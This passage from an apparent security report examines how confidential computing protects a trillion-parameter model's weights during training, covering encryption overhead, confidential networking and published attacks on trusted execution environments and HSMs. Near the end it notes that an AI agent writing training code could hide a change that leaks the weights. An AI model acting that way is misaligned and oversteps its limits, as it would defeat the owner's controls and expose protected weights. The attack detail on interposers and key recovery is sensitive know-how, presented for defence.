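How much encryption slows the illustrative run depends on the run's exact configuration. Suppose the model has 128 layers and represents each token with 25,600 numbers, which gives about 1 trillion parameters. Each of the 64 copies processes about 156,000 tokens per step, as 38 sequences of about 4,100 tokens. Tensor parallelism commonly needs four all-reduces per layer for each sequence, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. Each server holds eight layers, so its GPUs perform 38 × 8 × 4 = 1,216 all-reduces per step. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives 4 × 1,216 × 7 = 34,048 cryptographic operations per GPU per step.

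Each all-reduce sums about 210 MB of activations or their gradients, so each GPU sends about 450 GB per step. At Asad and Grunseid's speeds, encryption would add about 0.45 seconds. The 14 exchanges in each all-reduce, at 15 microseconds each, would add another 0.26 seconds over the step. Together that is about 6% of the 12-second step, and less if the GPUs can compute while they wait.

The same kind of estimate would have been too low for Asad and Grunseid's own dense model, though. Their measured overhead of 13%, or about 1.6 seconds per step, is safer for planning. It covers only the overhead inside a server, and traffic between servers adds more.

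The owner could reduce the NVLink traffic by splitting each layer four ways instead of eight and using 32 pipeline stages instead of 16. Each GPU would then take part in half as many all-reduces, with fewer exchanges in each, and its traffic would fall by 57%. By the estimate above, this would save about 0.45 seconds per step.

Tests of inference suggest that narrower splits reduce the slowdown. Verma and Drean served a large model on B300s under heavy load, and it kept 73% of its normal speed with a four-way split and 68% with an eight-way split. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1.5% and about 3% for another model.

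In training, a narrower split could easily lose more time than it saves. A pipeline stage waits for work at the start of each step and sits idle again at the end. With the simplest schedule, *p* stages processing *m* sequences are idle for a fraction (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. Going from 16 stages to 32 would raise this from 28% to 45%. Better schedules reduce the idle time, but saving 4% on encryption would not justify much more of it. The illustrative run should therefore keep its eight-way split.

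Expert parallelism is harder to judge. Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts training run, which relied on expert parallelism, took 11% longer under confidential computing, although they describe pipeline, expert and data parallelism as adding essentially no overhead. Sending tokens to experts involves many short messages, which took nearly four times as long in their tests.

In their inference tests, the model without tensor parallelism in its attention layers did have an advantage with long inputs. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, its loss fell from 11% to 2%, while the loss for a model that used tensor parallelism there rose from 9% to 14.5%. The two models differed in other ways, so tensor parallelism may not account for the whole difference.

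For smaller models that use data parallelism inside a server, sharding looks better than keeping a full copy on each GPU. Under fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores part of the weights and fetches the rest as needed. Lee and colleagues found that this needed only five collective operations per step for GPT-2 XL. With two GPUs, emulated encryption lengthened the step by 21%, compared with 62% for ordinary data parallelism with the best bucket size.

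The bucket size is a single setting, so it is easier to change than the layout. Large buckets allow less communication to overlap with the backward pass, so a team that tuned the bucket size without encryption should tune it again with encryption on. The team can do much of this on a single eight-GPU server by timing one pipeline stage with confidential computing on and off, because tensor-parallel traffic never leaves the server.

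## Encrypted traffic between servers

The 64 copies of the model in the illustrative run sit in different servers, so every GPU has to send gradients over the data-centre network at each step. Confidential GPU servers can't yet use the usual fast route for this, so the gradients have to pass through each server's CPU, which could slow training more than NVLink encryption does.

### The direct route and why confidential mode closes it

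Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards move data between two machines' memories without the processors copying it. The software first registers a region of memory with the card. Registration fixes the region in place so the card can find the data. The sending card reads the data and splits it into packets, and the receiving card writes their contents directly into its machine's memory.

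GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPUs. The GPU exposes part of its memory over PCIe, and the network card reads gradients directly from it, so they never enter the CPU's memory. NVIDIA uses a similar direct path for storage, which raises bandwidth and reduces delay and CPU load, according to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*. For servers with two or four Blackwell GPUs and several network cards, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells engineers to find the right card and interface for each GPU and to change the PCIe access-control settings.

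The firewall in a confidential GPU blocks access to this window from every outside device, including the network card. The copy engines still encrypt outgoing data for the virtual machine on the same server, but a GPU on another server doesn't have the key to decrypt it.

NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing in release notes covering Hopper and Blackwell. The notes separately list features that a later release might enable, and GPUDirect RDMA isn't among them. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that the feature was still blocked on their B200 server.

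### The route through the processor

Without the direct route, gradients travel from one GPU to another like this:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the gradients and places them in a bounce buffer in shared memory.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts them into protected memory.
3. The software encrypts them again with a key it shares with the receiving server, and puts the result in shared memory, because the network card can't read protected memory either.
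4. The network cards carry the encrypted data to shared memory on the other server.
5. Software in the receiving virtual machine decrypts the gradients, encrypts them for its own GPU and places them in another bounce buffer.
6. The receiving GPU decrypts the gradients and adds them to its own.

Each transfer therefore takes three encryptions and three decryptions, and software on the processors performs four of the six. In a ring of 64 GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 63 = 126 messages per step, which require 378 encryptions and 378 decryptions. The real numbers are much higher because the software splits each message into smaller pieces.

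The HSM can sign the certificates that attested servers use to recognise each other. Each server's private key should stay inside the virtual machine, because otherwise the host could set up an encrypted connection in the server's name.

The processors can probably handle the encryption. Each GPU in the illustrative run sends about 31 GB per step and receives the same amount. For eight GPUs, the four software operations process nearly 1 TB per step. At 13.9 GB/s per core, that would occupy about six of the more than 100 cores in a large server throughout the step.

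NVIDIA's software can't spread the work across cores that freely. Asad and Grunseid explain that each GPU's secure session runs on a single thread tied to one core. A GPU in a ring sends and receives at the same time, so if both directions share that core, each might get only half the measured copying speed.

The detour also uses the GPU's encryption keys much more heavily. In ordinary training, the link between processor and GPU carries little besides training data and checkpoints. With the detour, each GPU would exchange about 440 TB a day over it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe automatic key replacement, but according to NVIDIA's 2025 notes, this feature didn't work in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or on Blackwell GPUs running individually.

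According to the same notes, transfers in Hopper's eight-GPU mode fail when the software runs out of nonces, and the remedy is to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Each nonce has 96 bits, and a 96-bit counter would not run out in practice, so some of the bits presumably have another purpose. If the counter had only 32 bits and one key protected all of a GPU's outgoing pieces, at about 517 KB each, the counter would run out in ten days. An owner should ask NVIDIA for the real limit before a 90-day run.

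### An estimate for the illustrative run

No public benchmark appears to cover training across several confidential servers. The tests by Asad and Grunseid, by Verma and Drean, and by NVIDIA all used single servers with up to eight GPUs. The figures below are therefore estimates that combine the illustrative run's traffic with copying speeds measured inside one server.

Each GPU's 16-bit gradients take up 15.6 GB, the same as its 16-bit weights. A ring all-reduce over 64 copies makes each GPU send

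2 × (63/64) × 15.6 GB ≈ 31 GB

per step. The eight GPUs in a server hold different slices of the model, so they can't combine their gradients first to reduce the traffic.

The last column of the table assumes that the normal 12-second step already includes 0.6 seconds of this traffic and that none of the extra time overlaps with computation.

| Route | Speed per GPU | Time to send 31 GB | Length of the step |
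|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RDMA with a 400-gigabit card for each GPU | 50 GB/s | 0.6 s | 12 s |
| Through the processor, several processes per GPU | 34 GB/s | 0.9 s | 12.3 s |
| Through the processor, one process | 10 GB/s | 3.1 s | 14.5 s |
| The same, if both directions share the 10 GB/s | 5 GB/s | 6.2 s | 17.5 s |
| Through the processor at the slowest measured speed | 3.5 GB/s | 8.8 s | 20.2 s |

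The step takes 21% longer at 10 GB/s and 68% longer at 3.5 GB/s. The 34 GB/s in the second row comes from Yin and Wang's test of one-way copies, and nobody has shown that a training program can sustain that rate while also sending data over the network.

If the team sums gradients in 32 bits for accuracy and then sends out 16-bit weights, the traffic rises to about 46 GB sent per GPU, which takes 4.6 seconds at 10 GB/s. The pipeline stages also send activations to one another, which adds about 2 GB per GPU if the eight GPUs in a server divide the activations among themselves before sending, or 16 GB if each GPU sends a full copy.

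Overlapping communication with computation could hide part of the delay, but pipeline parallelism makes this difficult. A stage can't finish summing its gradients until it has processed the last of its 38 sequences. With the simplest schedule, the first stage finishes its backward pass last, about 2.3 seconds after the final stage. The final stage can send most of its gradients in that time. The first stage has no remaining computation to overlap with, and it needs its new weights first when the next step begins. The whole pipeline has to wait for it, so most of the 3.1 seconds still adds to the step time.

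Better schedules give each server several separate blocks of layers that finish at different times, so the server can send gradients for one block while computing another. A team could also apply each update one step late. At 10 GB/s, this would let nearly all the traffic overlap with computation, but it might affect how well the model learns.

A rack with 72 connected GPUs allows a more reliable saving. Suppose each rack holds the same pipeline stage from eight copies of the model. The GPUs first add up the eight sets of gradients over NVLink, and each then sends only its eighth of the result to the other racks. With eight racks per stage, each GPU sends

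2 × (7/8) × (15.6/8) GB ≈ 3.4 GB

over the network instead of 31 GB. Even at 10 GB/s, this takes only 0.34 seconds. The run would need 128 racks instead of 114, but the eight unused GPUs in each rack could serve as spares.

### Encrypting the cable or excluding the host

Network cards can encrypt traffic in hardware much faster than this detour allows. The protocols they use differ in who can read the data along the way.

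MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link separately, usually with AES-GCM. A Semiconductor Engineering article promoting encryption hardware from the chip designer Rambus describes MACsec as an efficient way to protect AI training traffic over 800-gigabit links. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each packet, less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. Its original 32-bit packet counter would run out in about six minutes on a full 400-gigabit link, so a training cluster needs the extended 64-bit version. Each switch decrypts the packets and encrypts them again for the next link, so someone who controls a switch can read the gradients.

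IPsec encrypts packets end to end, so the switches can read the addresses but not the contents. Both ends have to store a key and a counter for each connection, which can be a burden in a large cluster where every GPU exchanges data with thousands of others.

Google published PSP in 2022 to reduce that burden. The receiving card holds a master key and recomputes each connection's key from a number in the packet header, so it doesn't have to store thousands of keys. PSP relies on other software to deliver the keys to the sender. If that software runs on the host, the host's administrator can read the keys and use them to decrypt the traffic.

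Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and supercomputer networks first published in June 2025, has an optional security layer. This layer lets all the network cards working on one job share a secret from which they derive their encryption keys. Sharing a secret makes it easy to set up thousands of connections, but an intruder who steals it from one server might read the whole job's traffic. The owner should replace the secret whenever a server leaves the job.

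In all these cases, the card receives unencrypted gradients from the server and encrypts them as they leave the server. The host's administrator can read the gradients before they reach the card, or reconfigure the card to send them somewhere else. Someone with a probe on the PCIe link inside the server could also read them.

| Protection | Where gradients are readable between the GPUs | Stops a cable tap | Stops a switch operator | Stops a host administrator |
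|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Servers, network cards and switches | Yes | No | No |
| IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet security in the card | Servers and network cards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encryption inside the confidential virtual machine | Protected memory only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TDISP and IDE without network encryption | Network cards, cables and switches | No | No | Only inside the server |
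| TDISP and IDE with encryption in the card | Verified network cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Encryption in the card can't replace the detour's own network encryption, because the card can read only shared memory. The gradients would have to be stored there unencrypted, and the host could read them.

### Admitting the network card to the protected area

TDISP and IDE, two parts of the PCIe standard, could bring back the direct route. IDE encrypts packets on the PCIe link and detects changes to them, which protects against a probe inside the server. TDISP deals with a dishonest host by letting a confidential virtual machine verify a device and then take control of it:

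1. Trusted firmware in the processor checks the device's certificate and sets up an encrypted session with it.
2. The processor and the device agree on keys for IDE.
3. The device locks its configuration and reports it, along with measurements of its firmware.
4. The virtual machine checks the report. If it accepts the device, the device can read and write protected memory directly.

If the host later tries to change the locked settings, the device leaves its trusted state and loses this access.

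Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work again on a platform that supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. If only the GPU used TDISP, the network card would still be outside the protected area. The processor has to support TDISP too. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must let IDE traffic pass through. Many GPU servers have such switches, so a new processor may not be enough.

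Even with both devices admitted, their traffic may not travel directly between them. The TDISP standard includes an optional command for setting up a direct encrypted stream between two devices. Without it, the gradients might have to go through the processor, though without the software encryption that makes this route slow today.

IDE also ends at the network card, which decrypts the gradients when they arrive over PCIe and must encrypt them again for the network, for example with IPsec or PSP. Because the card handles gradients in plaintext, attestation has to cover its firmware. With one card per GPU, the illustrative run would need 8,192 more attestation reports.

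If two GPUs could agree on a key, the gradients could stay encrypted all the way between them, and the owner wouldn't have to trust the network cards. A training team could try this by encrypting gradients in a program on the GPU, but that would take computing time away from training, and the copy engine would still encrypt the data again when it left the GPU.

### What an owner could use in late 2026

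Network cards that encrypt with IPsec and MACsec are already on sale, but TDISP has taken longer. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as an alternative to bounce buffers on Blackwell, given a compatible processor, firmware and drivers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

Linux support is still incomplete. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the groundwork for verifying PCIe devices and encrypting their links, starting with AMD processors. It did not complete the later steps where a confidential virtual machine accepts a device and gives it access to protected memory. Linux 6.18 had already added PSP encryption for TCP connections, but GPU clusters mostly use RDMA.

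NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is in full production. Its NVLink network connects GPUs only within the rack, and traffic between racks goes through ConnectX-9 network cards at 1.6 terabits a second per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At that speed, sending 31 GB would take about 0.15 seconds. If confidential mode still limited each GPU to 10 GB/s, 95% of that bandwidth would go unused.

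Nertney and Gilson mentioned a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing on Vera Rubin in their June 2026 talk. A rack contains 18 computers with four GPUs each, so "multi-node" may refer only to the computers in one rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for a single rack and doesn't mention the network beyond it. An owner can't conclude from either source that RDMA between racks works in confidential mode.

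On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to the Chinese press report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). The model's owner runs and verifies the whole server, and the company that supplies it stays outside the trusted boundary.

This might make the network problem easier. If the owner's verified software controls the network card, the supplier has no host administrator who can read the card's keys or redirect its traffic, so encryption in the card becomes much more useful. A probe on an unencrypted PCIe link could still capture the gradients. NVIDIA presents the option as a way to deploy models and doesn't say whether GPUDirect RDMA works with it, so a training team would need to ask NVIDIA.

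### Training at more than one site

A single site may not have enough electricity for a very large training run, so some companies divide the work between data centres. Traffic between the sites then passes through cables and buildings that they don't control, where someone could record it unnoticed.

Suppose the illustrative run puts 32 copies of the model at each of two sites. At each step, each site adds up its own gradients and sends the 2 TB total to the other. Sending it over the full 12 seconds would require a connection of about 1.3 terabits a second in each direction, and sending it in one second would require 16 terabits a second.

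Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. A single ring connecting sites that far apart would incur this delay in each of its 126 rounds, or about 0.6 seconds per training step. The software can reduce the delay to that of a few crossings by adding up the gradients within each site first.

Encryption is a small part of the overhead here. If the 512 servers at a site share the work, each encrypts 3.9 GB per step for the other site, which takes one core about 0.3 seconds. The long-distance connection will almost certainly be the bottleneck.

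If the only HSM is at one site, a broken connection between the sites affects the other site in the same way as an HSM outage. A second HSM at the other site, with a copy of the root key, avoids this.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces traffic by letting each copy of the model train on its own for many steps. Suppose *k* copies start from the same weights θ. Each one trains for *H* steps with Adam and reaches its own weights θᵢ. The copies then compute the average change

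Δ = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimiser uses Δ and earlier changes to update the shared weights θ. All the copies then continue training from the updated weights.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a distributed training method, and used it to train eight copies of a model that exchanged updates every 500 steps. It performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters. Their 2025 follow-up, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, continues training during the exchange and compresses each transmitted number to four bits.

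Other groups have tried similar methods on larger models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers across three continents, exchanging updates every 100 steps in an 8-bit format. The 2025 paper DiLoCoX tested another version over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection.

| Method | Largest model | Reported saving | Reported effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 million parameters | 500 times less communication | Matched ordinary training with eight copies |
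| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 400 times less data | No ordinary run of the same size for comparison |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Billions | About 100 times less bandwidth | Similar to ordinary training |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 357 times faster than plain all-reduce on a slow connection | Negligible loss |

The developers reported these results themselves and measured savings in different ways, so the third column can't be used to rank the methods. The illustrative model is more than nine times the size of the largest one in the table. A separate Google study of how DiLoCo scales found that quality fell as the number of copies rose, but that the drop was smaller for larger models. This is more encouraging for a run split between two sites than for one with 64 independent copies.

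If the two sites exchanged 16-bit updates every 500 steps, they would send 2 TB to each other every 100 minutes. This would average 2.7 gigabits a second, compared with 1.3 terabits for ordinary training. Four-bit updates would reduce the average to about 0.7 gigabits.

The same method could almost eliminate the time lost to the detour inside one data centre. Even at 3.5 GB/s, an exchange would take 8.8 seconds out of every 100 minutes, or 0.15% of the time. But each of the 64 copies would need its own optimiser statistics, because the copies would no longer make the same updates. Each GPU would store 109 GB of training state, compared with a 1.7 GB share in the original layout. The old shared weights and the second optimiser's statistics could add 62 GB, which would leave very little room on a 192 GB GPU.

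With two sites, each site can keep its 32 copies synchronized and divide the statistics among them, so memory isn't a problem. But a complete checkpoint would grow to up to 36 TB, with 14 TB from each site and up to 8 TB of shared data. The servers would have to encrypt all of this data and request data keys for both sites.

Updates exchanged less often also need as much protection as ordinary gradients, because an eavesdropper could replay them in the same way and would have far fewer to record. Over 90 days, ordinary training produces 648,000 sets of gradients, but exchanging updates every 500 steps would produce only 1,296.

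DiLoCo also does not bring two-site training within RAND's suggested limit on data leaving a protected site, which was 100 GB a year for this model. With 16-bit updates, each site would send about 2,600 TB in 90 days. Even with four-bit updates, it would send about 650 TB. The owner would have to treat both data centres and the connection between them as one protected site and apply the limit to everything that leaves it.

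## How the protection can fail

HSM custody protects the weights only if the TEEs keep their memory private and report accurately on the software they run. The encrypted traffic must also reveal little, the module must use its keys only as the owner intends, and the approved training code must not leak the weights itself. Researchers or thieves have made each of these conditions fail on real systems.

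### Reading secrets from the memory bus

The wires between a server's processor and its memory modules form the memory bus. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory and processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel third-generation Xeon | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
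| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel third-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP | Active interposer, under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; AMD guests also at risk |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Passive interposer, under $1,000, and control of the host's operating system | Intel's provisioning key; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

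SecurityWeek gives the price for WireTap, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, gives the price for that attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives its own. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. On current servers, the encryption depends only on the key and the address, without the changing nonces used in AES-GCM, so identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's older design for desktop processors didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB, while the server version supports 1 TB.

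Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a signing key. To create a signature in the common ECDSA scheme, a program picks a secret random number *k* and looks up entries in a precomputed table according to the bits of *k*. Someone watching the bus can learn what each encrypted entry looks like and then see which ones the program fetches, which reveals *k*. The signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, with

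*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

where *z* is a hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

One signature is therefore enough to obtain a key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key this way. WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and TEE.fail took three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

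An attacker with a passive interposer would do much better to steal a key than to try to read the weights directly. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, and weights vary too much for an attacker to build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. Most of the weights are also in GPU memory, which doesn't use the bus that the interposer monitors.

The manufacturers regard these attacks as outside the protection they promise. Intel keeps its earlier position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gives the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In its guidance on the two DDR4 attacks, Intel says that an integrity mode on its newer processors can help against attacks like Battering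 RAM, in which the interposer redirects memory addresses, but it doesn't claim that this mode stops passive reading. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption.

A vendor may still fix an attack that it calls "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, and AMD released updates for it in December 2025. But fixing the memory encryption requires new processors.

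### Why a stolen attestation key defeats key release

Suppose an attacker has extracted an Intel provisioning key and copied the run's encrypted checkpoints. The attacker contacts the key service from a computer with no TEE, and the service sends a nonce. The attacker puts the nonce, a new public key and the approved software measurement into a report, then signs it with an attestation key certified with the stolen key. The report passes every check, so the HSM unwraps the data key as designed, and the key service encrypts it to the attacker's public key.

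In this attack, the root key never leaves the HSM, and the HSM's log shows a normal request. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so requiring the latest firmware wouldn't have helped.

They also passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running GPU programs with no TEE protection. Binding each GPU's report to its encrypted connection should prevent this relay attack.

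If the policy lets any approved server unwrap any data key, an attacker with one stolen attestation key can decrypt whole checkpoints. Letting each processor unwrap only the keys for its own position limits the attacker to 13.7 GB, about a thousandth of the training state. That is a good reason to keep the narrower rule except while resharding.

The list of approved processors suggested earlier gives further protection against stolen keys. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a key taken from a server the attacker bought second-hand would identify a chip that is not on the list. Sakurai's tool lets an organisation sign certificates for the identities of its own chips, which a verifier checks alongside the normal attestation. This added about 5.2 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine, or roughly five seconds for all 1,024 servers if one verifier checked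 them in turn. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors. AMD's version shows which cloud provider runs a machine, but AMD intends it for providers, not their customers.

None of this helps if the attacker can open a server on the list. Sakurai excludes that case and leaves physical security and procurement to the organisation. A technician who fits an interposer inside the data centre could obtain a key with an approved identity. The owner could withdraw that server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD, but would first have to notice the theft.

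### Flaws that need no physical access

A cloud operator can sometimes forge a report without opening the server. AMD tries to stop old, vulnerable firmware from passing as new firmware by giving each version a different signing key. The processor starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, so that in simplified form firmware version *v* receives

*s*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root)

where the exponent is the number of times the processor applies the hash function H. Newer firmware can compute the seeds of older versions by hashing further, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to get a newer seed.

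The scheme fails if the root seed leaks. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it with a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. The attacker needs control of the host and its stored firmware, which a cloud operator normally has. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed.

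The owner's policy should refuse Milan processors altogether. Requiring newer firmware doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can claim any version. Nor does accepting only chips on an approved list, because a dishonest operator can run the attack on an approved server.

Software updates can fix many other flaws. Google reviewed the firmware behind Intel TDX during 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let the host take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and four that leaked the firmware's own protected memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The features under review had added nearly 35,000 lines of code. They include live migration, which moves a running virtual machine between servers. A training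 run restarts from checkpoints and has little use for live migration, so an owner could reasonably ask to have it disabled.

AMD has had similar problems. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a hidden setting that let the host corrupt a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its working data. Shen and Qin list several other flaws, including one in which the host misroutes data inside the processor during start-up. AMD's fixes raise the version number in the attestation report, so a key-release policy can require them, but the owner still has no defence against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

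Research on GPUs is at an earlier stage. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to alter an NVIDIA GPU's page tables, which control the memory a program may use. Rowhammer flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing a neighbouring row. The attack tampered with models, stole cryptographic keys and gained extra privileges on the CPU, but the researchers completed it on only one GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) found that automatic page migration weakens the separation between customers who share one Grace Hopper GPU. The illustrative run doesn't share its GPUs, so an attacker would first have to get malicious code into the training job.

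The host also keeps some control over NVLink. Yin and Wang found that B300 customers can't yet include the NVLink switches' routing tables, or the software that sets them, in the attestation evidence. A dishonest operator could therefore change the routes without failing attestation. Blackwell's link encryption should still hide the data being sent, so the operator is more likely to cause disruption or see which GPUs communicate.

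### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its size or timing. Someone watching the illustrative run's storage network would see 14 TB arrive every 30 minutes. At 14 bytes per parameter, they could infer that the model has about 1 trillion parameters. Bursts of gradient traffic would show that a step takes 12 seconds, and a change in their timing could reveal a fault or a new batch size.

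The servers could partly hide the model's size by padding every checkpoint to 20 TB, since a smaller model's checkpoints would then look the same, but storage and write time would rise by 43%. Most owners would probably rather accept that an observer can estimate the size.

Memory access patterns reveal more detail. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) showed that addresses cross the bus unencrypted even when the data is encrypted. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching the memory and PCIe buses, and that encryption now makes this harder. A dense model's weights are fairly safe from this, because the program reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights' values. In a mixture-of-experts model, the pattern could show which experts each piece of text uses, but that mainly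 reveals information about the text, not the weights.

Keys are more exposed, because cryptographic code may read from different memory addresses for different keys. The TDXRay and SNPeek tools trace these access patterns in Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines. AMD's *TDXRay* recommends constant-time code, whose running time and memory addresses don't depend on a secret. AMD's *SNPeek* also points to new protections in Zen 5. These measures help against a malicious host but not against an interposer. Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from constant-time code on Zen 5 because the encrypted values revealed the secret.

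Customers who share a server can also observe each other's GPU activity. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, gave an attacker one GPU and a victim another in the same server. The attacker repeatedly timed reads of its own data in the host's memory. When the victim's GPU wrote to many different memory pages, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer, because both GPUs used the same memory controller.

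The attacker used these delays to estimate the length of a language model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and could often tell whether the model had refused a request. The attack needs steady traffic from GPU to host, and it failed on a production system where traffic came in short bursts. It worked about two-thirds of the time on new victim processes. Placing customers on separate memory controllers nearly removed the signal.

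Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to send hidden data at 20 bits a second. At that rate, the 2 TB of weights would take about 25,000 years to send, but a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds. The illustrative run avoids this channel by using whole servers, but any slow leak could still carry keys.

### Stealing a key and misusing the module

The software that HSMs run can have flaws. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, showed that they could take over one manufacturer's HSM through its normal command interface without logging in. They could extract all its secrets and install altered firmware that stayed in place after an update. The manufacturer released a fix.

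FIPS 140-3 validation covers only the firmware version listed on the certificate, so a version that fixes a security flaw may not be validated yet. An owner who must use validated modules then has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate.

An owner who worries about flaws in one product could wrap each data key twice, under root keys in modules from two manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break both modules. The second wrapping doubles the requests to 2,048 per checkpoint, which is still a light load, but an outage of either module would stop the run from loading checkpoints.

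Badly chosen permissions can expose a key even when the module has no flaw. Programs commonly control HSMs through a standard called PKCS #11, which marks each key with its allowed uses. In 2003, the cryptographer Jolyon Clulow showed that some combinations are unsafe. If a key is allowed both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data, an attacker can have the module wrap a secret key and then decrypt the result as if it were data, which reveals the secret key. The run key should therefore only wrap and unwrap data keys, and changing its permissions should require the quorum.

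More often, an attacker would simply use permissions that a server already has. This does less lasting damage than stealing the run key:

| | The attacker steals the run key | The attacker misuses the HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | None after the theft | A connection for every request |
| What the attacker can decrypt | Every checkpoint under that key, including later ones | Only checkpoints whose data keys the HSM unwraps |
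| Evidence in the HSM's log | None when the attacker decrypts files | One entry per data key |
| Effect of disabling the key | None on files the attacker can copy | Stops new requests |

Even under the earlier example limit of 5,000 requests an hour, an attacker with access to every position can unwrap the 1,024 data keys for a complete checkpoint in about 12 minutes.

The HSM's log is useful only if someone can tell theft from normal work. If servers save checkpoints with a public key, as described earlier, the HSM unwraps keys only when a server loads a checkpoint. The owner can then compare the log with the cluster's record of restarts. A thousand unwrapping requests without a restart should raise an alarm and suspend the run key's permission. An attacker who waits for a real hardware failure, or causes one, is harder to spot, although a second request for the same data key would still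 look odd.

### When the approved code leaks the weights

Training code has to read the weights and write checkpoints. An insider could add a few lines that save a second copy under a different key, or hide pieces of the weights in a log. Once the owner approves this code, its measurement is on the approved list, so the TEE protects it from interference and the HSM supplies its keys. An AI agent that writes training code could make the same change.

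Malicious code can also come from outside the company. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version received the malicious package, which collected files from their machines, including login keys. A large training program depends on hundreds of outside packages, and few program owners read them all.

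Several defences address different parts of this problem:

- Two people who didn't write a change should review it before the quorum approves the new version. This stops a lone insider with an obvious change, but reviewers can miss a well-hidden one, and they can collude.
- Reproducible builds catch a dishonest builder but not malicious source code, which every builder would compile identically.
- The owner can keep its own copies of all outside packages and accept only exact versions by their hashes. This would have blocked the PyTorch attack, but not a package that was already malicious when the owner copied it.

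The owner can also restrict what the training code can do. A small, separate program inside the TEE could hold the data keys, encrypt every checkpoint and control all other output from the TEE. The training code would pass the weights to this program but never have access to the keys. Reviewers could study the program closely because it would be short and rarely change.

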